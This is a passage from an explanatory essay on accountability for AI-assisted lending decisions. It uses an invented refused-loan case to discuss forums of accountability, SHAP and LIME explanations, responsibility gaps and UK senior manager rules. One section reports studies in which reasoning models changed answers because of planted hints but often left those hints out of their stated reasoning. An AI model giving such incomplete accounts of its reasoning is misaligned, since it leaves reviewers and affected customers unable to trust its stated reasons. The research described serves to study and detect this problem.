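# Accountability for AI-assisted financial judgments, and when model output may count in formal decisions

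## What does it mean to be accountable for a judgment that a model helped to make?

Banks, insurers and asset managers have used statistical models for decades, for example to score borrowers, price motor policies and flag suspicious payments. For a long time, a competent analyst could usually trace a model's calculation by hand. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a person wrote, has made this much harder. Large language models, which produce fluent text in reply to a prompt, have since brought model output into memos and letters that staff used to write themselves. Somebody still signs the decision, and the firm still has to answer for it. Accountability for these judgments is about who must answer, to whom, and what they must be able to show.

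### A refused loan

In an invented case, a baker who is a sole trader, and so personally liable for her business's debts, asks a bank for a loan of 50,000. A machine-learning model estimates a 6.2% chance that she will default (fail to repay as agreed), above the bank's limit of 5%. A language model drafts the credit memo, the internal document that sets out the grounds for the decision. A loan officer signs the refusal, and six months later the baker complains.

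The model's estimate of 6.2% implies that about six in a hundred applicants like the baker would default. Refusing the loan may therefore be sound policy even if this baker would have paid every instalment, and nothing that happens to one borrower could prove the estimate wrong. People at the bank chose the 5% limit, presumably by weighing the interest on good loans against the losses on bad ones, and they can give their reasons. They may not be able to explain why the model estimated 6.2% rather than 4.8%.

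The credit model turns facts about an applicant into one predictive score, and the bank can later compare thousands of these scores with what borrowers actually did. The memo is harder to check because there is no single later outcome to compare it with. A language model can write that the baker's turnover is too volatile when the score depended on something else. An agent, a system that uses a generative model to take actions through software tools, could fetch the baker's account history, run the score, write the memo and send the refusal before any officer had opened the file.

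### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

People often call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that it behaves openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which some body can hold an actor to account. The second sense is more useful here because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

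Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. When the baker's complaint reaches an ombudsman, the bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. A page on the bank's website about its "responsible use of AI" would provide transparency, which can help a forum but involves no scrutiny by one. An internal rule that caps what the model may decide would be a form of control, which can work entirely in advance. Accountability concerns what someone has already done, although people who expect questions later tend to behave differently beforehand.

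Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress.

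He was writing about European public institutions, but his definition fits banks reasonably well, because his actor may be an organisation or a person and his forums already include courts, auditors and supervisory authorities. The most important word for banks is "conduct". The bank bought or built the model, tested it or failed to, set the limit, and told the officer how much weight to give the score. It could give a decent account of all this without knowing why the model produced 6.2%. It is harder to say whether that account should satisfy anyone, since people like the baker want to know why the bank refused them in particular.

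The model cannot replace the bank as the actor, because it owes nobody an explanation and no forum can fine or dismiss it, even though it can produce a paragraph that reads like a justification. Four UK regulators took a similar position on 30 October 2026 in a statement about personal agents, which buy things or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), they said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

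Causal responsibility is a separate matter of who or what made the difference to the outcome. In the baker's case, that could include the data scientist who chose the training data, the committee that set the limit and the officer who signed. Finding causes is one task in an accountability process. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists it alongside establishing facts, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given, and being able to sanction. A person may also be accountable for something that others caused, as a minister is for a department.

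Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. A bank that treated the baker lawfully may owe her nothing but still have to answer her complaint. Blame is a judgment that someone was at fault. A loan officer who carefully followed sensible instructions may deserve no blame, though he can still expect questions about his signature.

### Many hands and three lines

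So many people contribute to a decision like this that an outsider struggles to pick out who should answer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes organisational conduct as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can deal with it in four ways:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the work of identifying individuals.
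- It can start with the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. The UK's rules for senior managers, named people answerable for defined areas of a firm, borrow something from this approach.
- It can hold any member answerable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to square with ordinary moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies.
- It can judge each person on his or her own contribution.

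He considers the last of these the fairest. It is also the most demanding, because the forum needs evidence of who did what. That evidence is harder to get when a model is involved, since some contributors may work for a vendor and some of the choices that mattered may lie in training data the loan officer has never seen.

Financial firms usually divide the work into three lines. The business units are the first line. They make the decisions and own the resulting risks, so this line includes the loan officer and the managers who chose to use the model. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They set standards, test what the business does and can object to it. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two did their jobs and reports to the board or its audit committee.

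AI seems to cause the most discomfort in the second line. The Bank of England met banks and insurers at three private roundtables in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that second-line caution may be delaying AI projects. Participants disagreed about whether that caution was excessive. Possible causes included a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to be able to demonstrate full compliance. By contrast, some firms deployed tools before settling who would govern them, according to observations on AI practice published in October 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that those firms then had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions, and that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

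### Who may ask the bank for an account

The bank also has to answer to several forums. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they tend to reach different verdicts. In the baker's case, the forums might be the following, though the details vary by country.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
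| The baker | Why the bank refused her, whether its facts about her were right, what would change the answer | A complaint to an outside body |
| The bank's complaints staff | Whether the officer followed procedure and whether the bank should put something right | An apology, a fresh decision |
| Risk and compliance | Whether the model suited loans of this kind and whether the officer could have overruled it | Limits on the model, or its withdrawal |
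| Internal audit | Whether the business and the risk staff carried out their checks and kept proof | A report to the board |
| The board | Whether one bad refusal points to a fault across the whole loan book | Changes of policy or of staff |
| An ombudsman | Whether the bank treated this customer fairly | A finding in her favour, binding in some countries |
| The financial supervisor | Whether the bank controls its models and treats customers properly as a group | Restrictions, fines, action against individuals |
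| The data protection authority | Which personal data the bank used, and how far a person took part in the decision | An order or a fine |
| A court | Whether the bank broke a legal duty to the baker | Damages or an order |

An answer that serves one of these may be useless to another. Suppose the bank shows its supervisor that, over 20,000 past loans, borrowers whom the model scored at around 6% defaulted about 6% of the time. That is good evidence about the model, but the baker would learn almost nothing from it, and it would not reveal that the bank had recorded someone else's missed payments under her name. An ombudsman might find that mistake without learning anything about the bank's other files.

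The baker is also the weakest forum on the list when she acts alone. She can ask questions and judge the answers, but most consequences have to come from bodies she can complain to. Bovens has a similar doubt about clients and interest groups as forums for public agencies, because they often have no power to pass judgment on an agency or sanction it.

### Why nobody can explain the 6.2%

"We can't explain the model" can mean at least three things. A company may keep the workings secret, the people who deal with the system may lack the technical training to follow it, or the model may be too large and intricate for anyone to follow, even an expert with complete access. Burrell (2016) drew these distinctions in *How the machine 'thinks'* for systems that classify and rank people, including those used for credit scoring and loan qualification.

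Secrecy is the easiest of these to fix, at least in principle. A legislature can compel disclosure to a supervisor or a court, and a bank can pay for access or build its own model. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) mentions audit rights and openness about training data, model behaviour and limitations among the terms firms now seek in AI contracts. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

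A bank can fix a lack of training by spending money, though this takes time. It can hire people who understand the model and teach the loan officer what its output does and does not mean. The law can require competence, but it cannot supply specialists when every other bank is also looking for them. No one expects the baker to take a course in statistics, so somebody at the bank has to be able to explain the output to her in plain language.

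Complexity is different, and a small amount of arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the score comes from gradient-boosted trees, a common technique for tabular data such as loan records. The software builds several hundred small decision trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. A tree consists of a few yes-or-no splits (did turnover fall by more than a tenth? was the overdraft in use for half the month?) and ends in a small positive or negative number. The software adds these numbers to a starting value, giving a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

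*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The baker's 6.2% corresponds to a total of about −2.72, and the 5% limit to about −2.94, so she exceeded the limit by 0.23. That gap is the net result of hundreds of tiny contributions, many of which depend on combinations of facts. Heavy overdraft use, for example, might count against a baker with falling sales but hardly at all against one with rising sales. An analyst with full access could print every tree and verify every sum, and still be unable to explain the result to her in plain language.

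Neither money nor law can directly make an opaque model understandable. A bank can pay for a simpler model, or a legislature could require one, but that replaces the opaque model without helping the bank understand it. The bank can also use methods that compute an explanation after the fact, though whether those methods are reliable is a separate question. Or it can test what the model does without understanding how it does it. In a passage that DataEthics quotes, Burrell recommends combining regulation or audits, especially of how the algorithms work in practice, with more transparent alternatives and education for the public and the people who write the code.

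Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables had already moved towards testing. Several participants argued that the traditional approach of understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI, and that risk management should rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails. They have an interest in saying so, since the older kind of review takes time and money. But the regulator concedes part of the point. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA acknowledges firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, but consistently says they cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors.

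What a bank is accountable for depends largely on why it doesn't understand the model. If it never asked the vendor or never trained the officer, its ignorance is part of the conduct it has to justify. If nobody can understand the model, the bank instead has to justify choosing such a model for this kind of loan. Banks have an obvious incentive to blame complexity when the real problem is that nobody negotiated the contract.

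### How much of this is already happening

Financial firms already use AI a good deal, at least in Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, reports the Bank's fourth survey with the FCA. According to Legal 500's summary, 86% of the 196 respondents said they used AI. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, Lewis Silkin notes, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The baker's bank, with its score, drafted memo and human signature, would look fairly ordinary among these firms.

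Agents seem less common in Hong Kong, though the comparison is rough. The securities regulator there surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026) puts the share already using agents at 30%, with another 25% running pilots.

The British percentages describe the firms that replied to a voluntary survey (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*) and should not be read as a measure of the whole sector. The 2024 edition put AI use at 75%, with 118 respondents, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Some of the rise to 86% may come from changes since then in the mix of firms and the scope of the questions. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 62% of all high-materiality systems, those that matter most given their purpose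 and the business that depends on them.

Third parties supplied 53% of these high-materiality systems, compared with 39% of AI systems overall. Secrecy is therefore a problem for the models a forum is most likely to ask about. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems. The firms were describing their own understanding, and they have little reason to understate it.

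## What can be learned about why a model gave a particular output?

A bank that cannot follow its model's calculations can still learn a good deal about why the model led it to refuse an applicant. It can rerun the model with some of the applicant's details changed, or use software that attributes part of the score to each detail. The results look like reasons, but they depend on choices that analysts make and the applicant never sees.

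"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no agreed definitions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, uses "explainability" for how far someone can tell a person why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for how far a person can understand the model's inner workings. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, roughly reverses the terms. There, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. NIST is revising the framework. Until the two bodies agree, a bank that writes "interpretability" into a vendor contract should probably define it.

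Under the Basel definitions, both qualities come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "to a certain extent". An explanation can cover either the model's general behaviour or a single output, such as the baker's 6.2%.

### Models that a person can read

Some models need no separate explanation. A loan officer can follow the branches of a small decision tree from the first question to the result. Logistic regression, long the standard method in credit scoring, multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed weights with curves, so an extra 1,000 of debt can count for more at one level of debt than at another, but it still adds up the contributions. An analyst can print those contributions to see the exact calculation.

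Reading a model's rules can explain its output only if the model is small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow about seven rules or nodes at once. A person could read each branch of a decision tree with 400 branches, but couldn't follow the whole tree at once.

Adding up the separate effects of each fact can also miss how the facts interact. Suppose the baker's file contained only two facts, that she has more debt than most applicants and that she has made some late payments. With both facts set to ordinary reference values, the bank's model estimates a 3.0% chance of default. Her debt alone raises that to 4.0%, and her late payments alone raise it to 3.6%. Together they raise it to 6.2%, more than the 4.6% that adding their separate effects would give.

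A logistic regression that matched the first three estimates would add the two effects and give 4.8%, which is under the bank's 5% limit, so the baker would have got her loan. An analyst could fix this by adding a term for debt combined with late payments, but would first have to know that the combination mattered. Boosted trees pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them, which is a large part of why people use them.

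### Explaining a score after the event

The best-known method for explaining such a model afterwards is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between her score and a reference score. The formula for the share of fact *j* is:

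*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

There are *d* facts, and the sum runs over every set *S* of facts that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and the remaining facts have values from other people's records. In effect, the analyst adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much *v* changes when fact *j* is added.

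The baker's file has two facts, which can be added in two orders. If her debt comes first, it moves the estimate from 3.0% to 4.0%, or 1.0 point. If it comes second, it moves the estimate from 3.6% to 6.2%, or 2.6 points. The average is 1.8. Her late payments add 0.6 points if they come first and 2.2 if they come second, for an average of 1.4. The two averages add up to 3.2 points, the gap between 3.0% and 6.2%. The bank could tell her that debt was the main reason and late payments the second.

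Now suppose the analyst uses a reference group of applicants who also have late payments. The starting estimate becomes 3.6%. Adding the baker's own late payments doesn't change it, because everyone in the group has them, so the analyst attributes all 2.6 points to her debt. Late payments are no longer given as a reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

Both answers are correct. The shares of 1.8 and 1.4 explain why the bank refused the baker when it would have accepted an ordinary applicant, and the 2.6 explains why it refused her when it would have accepted other people who had paid late. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, make the general point that the choice of reference data is part of what the method calculates, so more computing power will not settle which data to use. Somebody therefore has to decide which comparison the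 baker is entitled to.

That decision could matter a great deal to her. If the bank has recorded someone else's late payments under her name, she might not know to dispute them unless the explanation lists late payments rather than only debt.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each one through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies that resemble the real record counting for more. The weights in the linear model then serve as the reasons. It is hard to decide how quickly a copy should lose influence as it becomes less like the applicant. In the baker's case, if all four combinations of the two facts count equally, debt gets 1.8 and late payments get 1.4, as with SHAP. If the combination least like her counts for almost nothing, the figures become 2.6 and 2.2.

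A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the outcome, ideally the smallest one. Either of two changes would have led the bank to lend to the baker. With ordinary debt, her estimate would have been 3.6%. Without the late payments, it would have been 4.0%, even though SHAP gives those payments a value of zero when the reference group has late payments too.

| Method | Debt | Late payments |
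|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ordinary applicants as reference | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| SHAP, applicants with late payments as reference | 2.6 points | 0 |
| LIME, all combinations counting equally | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| LIME, only close copies counting | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Counterfactual | Ordinary debt would have secured the loan | No late payments would have secured the loan |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical accounts. They are also easy to verify, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered record. But finding the smallest change requires a common scale for debts and late payments, and someone has to choose it. A counterfactual also describes only the model's behavior, so a customer who makes the change may still be refused. If the baker pays off her debt, she will have less money in her account,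 which may count against her. The bank may also have changed the model or the limit by the time she reapplies.

### How often the reasons change

Real files contain more than two facts. With 20 facts, an exact Shapley calculation needs 524,288 combinations for each fact, so general-purpose SHAP software uses a random sample of them, and its results depend partly on chance. Tree models have faster exact methods that avoid sampling, but someone must still choose a reference.

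Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary by chance. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and the same person, each time drawing a different sample of 100 background records. They did this for several kinds of model on four datasets, two of them about credit. One case, from a German credit dataset, was a neural network's high-confidence refusal of an applicant. The first run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A rerun ranked savings, the current account and credit history as the top three instead.

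The paper opens with that example because it is striking, but the researchers found substantial disagreement across their datasets and models, including for confident predictions. A hundred background records is a small sample, though SHAP's own tutorials commonly use that many. Other researchers have found that 1,000 records give steadier results but need more computing time. That is a real constraint, since one of Hwang and colleagues' runs, covering 9,000 cases, took about 24 hours on a specialised processor. Condensing the background data into a few typical records made repeated runs agree better, but the results could then differ sharply from those based on the full data, so a bank that gets the same explanations when it reruns them has shown only that they are repeatable.

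The reasons given for a model's output can also change when a bank retrains the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, while variables in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. On this evidence, a bank can be fairly confident about the leading factor in its model as a whole, but much less confident about lower-ranked ones.

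Different methods also disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts loan default, built from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation across the eight shared features was 0.43, where 1 means identical order, and with so few features the result could be due to chance. The study explained the model's output for at most 100 applicants, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. Still, a lender that gives applicants its top three or four reasons would give different ones depending on which method it used.

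The direction of an effect can vary just as much. In the same study, income pushed the score one way for 53% of the applicants whose scores were explained and the other way for the rest. Some of this variation makes sense, since the effect of an income depends on the size of the loan. But it means that an explanation such as "your income counted against you" may be true for only some applicants.

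Pratama and Tseng also found a problem that better software would not solve. A record of earlier default was among the strongest factors in a simple logistic regression but ranked sixteenth out of seventeen in their complex model. Defaults still mattered, because the complex model relied on a loan grade that, according to the researchers, already reflected the applicant's credit history. An explanation that cited the grade and left out the default would be faithful to the model but could still mislead the applicant about why the lender turned her down.

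There is often no way to check which explanation is right. Defaults among similar borrowers can test the 6.2%, but no later event will show whether the baker's debt should have counted for 1.8 points or 2.6. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this lack of a ground truth among the known limits of these methods, along with inaccuracy, instability and a failure to generalise from one set of data to another.

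They also warn that an explanation can look plausible and still mislead. Both SHAP and LIME work by feeding the model artificial records, many of which do not resemble any real applicant. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects such records and produces fair results for them, while discriminating against real people. More simply, a lender could try several reference groups and keep the explanation it liked best, and the baker would have no way of knowing.

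These methods still seem valuable as a source of leads for people who can run further tests, though they are weaker as a final answer for someone who can't. For example, if SHAP repeatedly ranks an applicant's postcode among the most influential inputs, a validator has a good reason to investigate, and can then alter the postcode and see whether the model's output changes.

### Should banks use only models that people can read?

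The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are readable from the start. She objected to explaining a black box afterwards, partly because an explanation that does not match the model perfectly must be wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which. An explanation that did match perfectly would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, as loan records mostly do.

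Credit data only partly support the common view that more accurate models are less explainable. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) calls this trade-off inevitable and reproduces a chart with deep learning at the top for performance and simple linear models at the bottom.

Pratama and Tseng compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, used the KS statistic, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how well a model's scores separate defaulters from other borrowers. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared boosted trees with language models that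 received the loan data as text, without special training for the task.

| Study | Loans | Simpler model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratama and Tseng | 32,581 | Logistic regression: AUC 0.866 | Random forest: 0.940; ensemble of five models: 0.954 |
| Geng and colleagues | 39,239 | Logistic regression: KS 28.8 | Boosted trees: KS 40.4 |
| AlMarri and colleagues | About 396,000 | Boosted trees: AUC 0.73 | Language models: AUC 0.61 to 0.67 |

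Tree-based models clearly outperformed logistic regression in Pratama and Tseng's test on 6,517 loan applications. The logistic regression would have refused 570 people who went on to repay. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, would have refused 44, and it also missed fewer defaults. Because logistic regression is readable, a lender can give a wrongly refused applicant a clear reason, but the applicant still doesn't get the loan.

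Further complexity improved predictions much less. The ensemble rejected 40 good applicants, compared with the random forest's 44, and caught six more defaults. Contrary to the chart, every neural network in the study did worse than the random forest. The language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested were the hardest of all to understand and predicted worse than ordinary boosted trees. The researchers describe their boosted trees as "transparent and interpretable", while others treat the same family of models as black boxes.

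The comparisons don't really refute Rudin either, because none includes a strong readable model, such as an additive model with a few well-chosen combinations of variables. Each compares complex models with a plain logistic regression or with no readable model at all. An analyst could use the boosted trees to discover that debt and late payments are worse together, then add that combination to a readable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body of insurance supervisors similarly suggests insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune more traditional models.

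A bank can reasonably prefer a complex model for loans if it has tested a good readable model on its own data and found the complex one more accurate by enough to matter. A general chart of accuracy against explainability cannot replace that test.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether it is by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it.

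Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an influential version of the test in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

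Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. A model might read that a Stanford professor favoured answer B, or that the model itself had picked B in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

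The exact rates deserve some caution. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests the difference may be because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and he used a looser standard of acknowledgement. Even within his study, the overall rate was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on how the answers were classified. Both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

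Some omissions would be particularly awkward in a bank. The models acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, and an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time. Credit files are full of similar material, such as last year's decision or a senior manager's note. These percentages come from quiz questions and may not carry over to lending, but a bank would be unwise to rule out similar omissions when a model works from its files.

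With a rougher keyword search, Young also found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers. A bank that keeps only the final answers may therefore discard the more informative part of the output.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This seems fair. A loan officer who writes "turnover has fallen" and leaves out his manager's remark may still have given a true reason. But the remark may be exactly what someone reviewing the decision needed to know.

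The evidence on credit data is thinner. AlMarri and colleagues asked three small language models whether various facts make repayment more or less likely, then used SHAP to estimate how those facts had affected the models' own predictions. The answers often matched the SHAP results. One exception was Gemma-2-9B's answer that high debt relative to income makes repayment less likely, although SHAP suggested that high values had raised its estimates of repayment. This mismatch could reflect an error in either the model's answer or the SHAP result. The researchers condensed their background data into five typical records, and Hwang and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut could distort SHAP results.

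### The memo in the baker's file

The language model at the baker's bank has a different task. It has to explain a score that another model produced, without access to that model's several hundred decision trees.

Geng and colleagues tested this situation with three commercial language models. They first supplied a ranking of the factors behind each score and asked for the ranking back. The language models made one error in 3,000 attempts, when one changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. The researchers then withheld the ranking, gave the language models only the applicant's details, the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and asked for the four most important factors. For the boosted-tree model, the language models' lists overlapped with the SHAP list by 10% to 23% on average. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would give an overlap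 of about 17%.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the overlap to between 20% and 38%. Newer language models than those in the study might guess better, but they would still be guessing. SHAP is also an imperfect measure, but that is little reason to trust a list that does about as well as chance.

A language model can misstate the reasons for a score even when it is given the right factors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main factors behind one applicant's risk score, each with a plus or minus sign to show whether it raised or lowered the risk. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the estimated chance of default was 94%. The model's paragraph attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the score. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the score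 far more than any other factor.

The researchers suspect that the language model's general associations about credit overrode the figures. That would fit the venture, which sounds risky, but not the income, since people usually associate a high income with lower risk. They note that one case with a small, older model cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an instruction to stick to the supplied factors is not enough. They propose that software check the finished text against the figures to confirm that it names only supplied factors, gets their direction right and includes the largest. If the text fails, the bank would send a standard template instead.

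The baker's memo gives volatile turnover as the reason. Even if the score had depended entirely on her debt and late payments, the language model might well have written the same sentence from the same application and the same 6.2%, because volatile turnover is a common and sensible reason to refuse a small business. If the sentence would be the same whatever had produced the score, it cannot help anyone find out what did. Good prose makes this harder to notice, since a clumsy or implausible memo would at least prompt the loan officer to look again.

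To learn whether turnover affected the 6.2% figure, someone at the bank has to rerun the credit model with a steadier turnover and see whether the figure changes.

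## Who answers when nobody involved can explain the output?

Suppose the bank reruns its credit model in every way its analysts can think of and still cannot satisfactorily explain the 6.2% to the baker. She can still complain, and someone will have to reply. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fairly be blamed for such a result, but UK financial regulation requires firms to name in advance the people who will answer if something goes wrong.

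### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the doubt its best-known form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for something only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual sets out how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves in some other way.
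3. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine. Its makers cannot read what it has learned, and it may go on learning in use, so neither they nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over what it does to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

If he is right, we must either blame people unjustly or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

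The third premise fits the lift better than the baker's loan. Her bank's credit model stays fixed until someone retrains it, so the bank could have predicted her score exactly by running her file the day before. But nobody could have said in advance which applicants the model would misjudge. The language model that drafted her memo is closer to the lift if a vendor keeps updating it, although its changes come from the vendor rather than from experience.

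### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had the opposite worry. In a 2019 article, she argued that the human nearest to an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Similarly, the human may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that human had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve had stuck open.

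The loan officer at the baker's bank is in a similar position. He sees a score above the limit and a fluent memo, and he probably has many other files to review. The bank will find his name on the decision if he overrules the model and the baker defaults, or if he accepts the score, refuses the loan, and her complaint succeeds.

Matthias and Elish could both be right. It may be unfair to blame anyone for a given output, but organisations may still blame someone, probably someone junior.

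### Responsibility for the choice to use a model

The usual reply to Matthias is that he looks for control in the wrong place. People at the bank chose to use the model, to use it for small businesses, and to refuse everyone above 5%, even though nobody chose the 6.2% figure. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising the dangers. He calls that "a different point", but a bank's responsibility is mostly about this kind of decision to put a system into use.

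| Person | What that person controlled | What someone could fairly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Which past loans the model learned from | Did they include enough businesses like the baker's? |
| Whoever approved the model | Whether it went into use, and for which loans | What testing did you see, and what would have made you say no? |
| Credit committee | The 5% limit | Why 5%, and what happens to applicants just above it? |
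| Head of small-business lending | How officers use the score, and who gets a second look | When did you last go through the complaints and overrides? |
| Loan officer | His signature, within his instructions | Did you see anything in the file that the model could not have known? |

In another footnote, Matthias also argues that statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss statistics too quickly. An error rate cannot show who was at fault for a particular long wait, but it does give the manufacturer a reason to fit a button that calls an attendant. Likewise, a bank that knows it will misjudge some applicants has a reason to offer a second look.

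There will still be cases where everyone did their job well but the bank turned away a good borrower. The bank can compensate that borrower without finding anyone at fault. Matthias himself observes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are no one's fault, but a bank that profits from a model has less claim to share the cost of the model's errors with everyone else.

Assigning responsibility for an output that nobody involved can explain runs into the problem of many hands, in which five people can each act reasonably while nobody is in charge of the whole. The UK's regime for senior managers is meant to prevent this.

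### How the UK names people in advance

Parliament created the regime after regulators struggled to connect banks' failures in the financial crisis to particular executives. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other regulated financial firms since 2019. The FCA enforces it alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness. Anyone who takes a designated top job needs their approval. Each of these people has a statement of responsibilities listing what he or she answers for, and a bank must also keep a map showing how the statements fit together.

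The statute then places a "duty of responsibility" on each senior manager. To penalise someone for failing in it, a regulator has to show four things:

- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the firm broke it.
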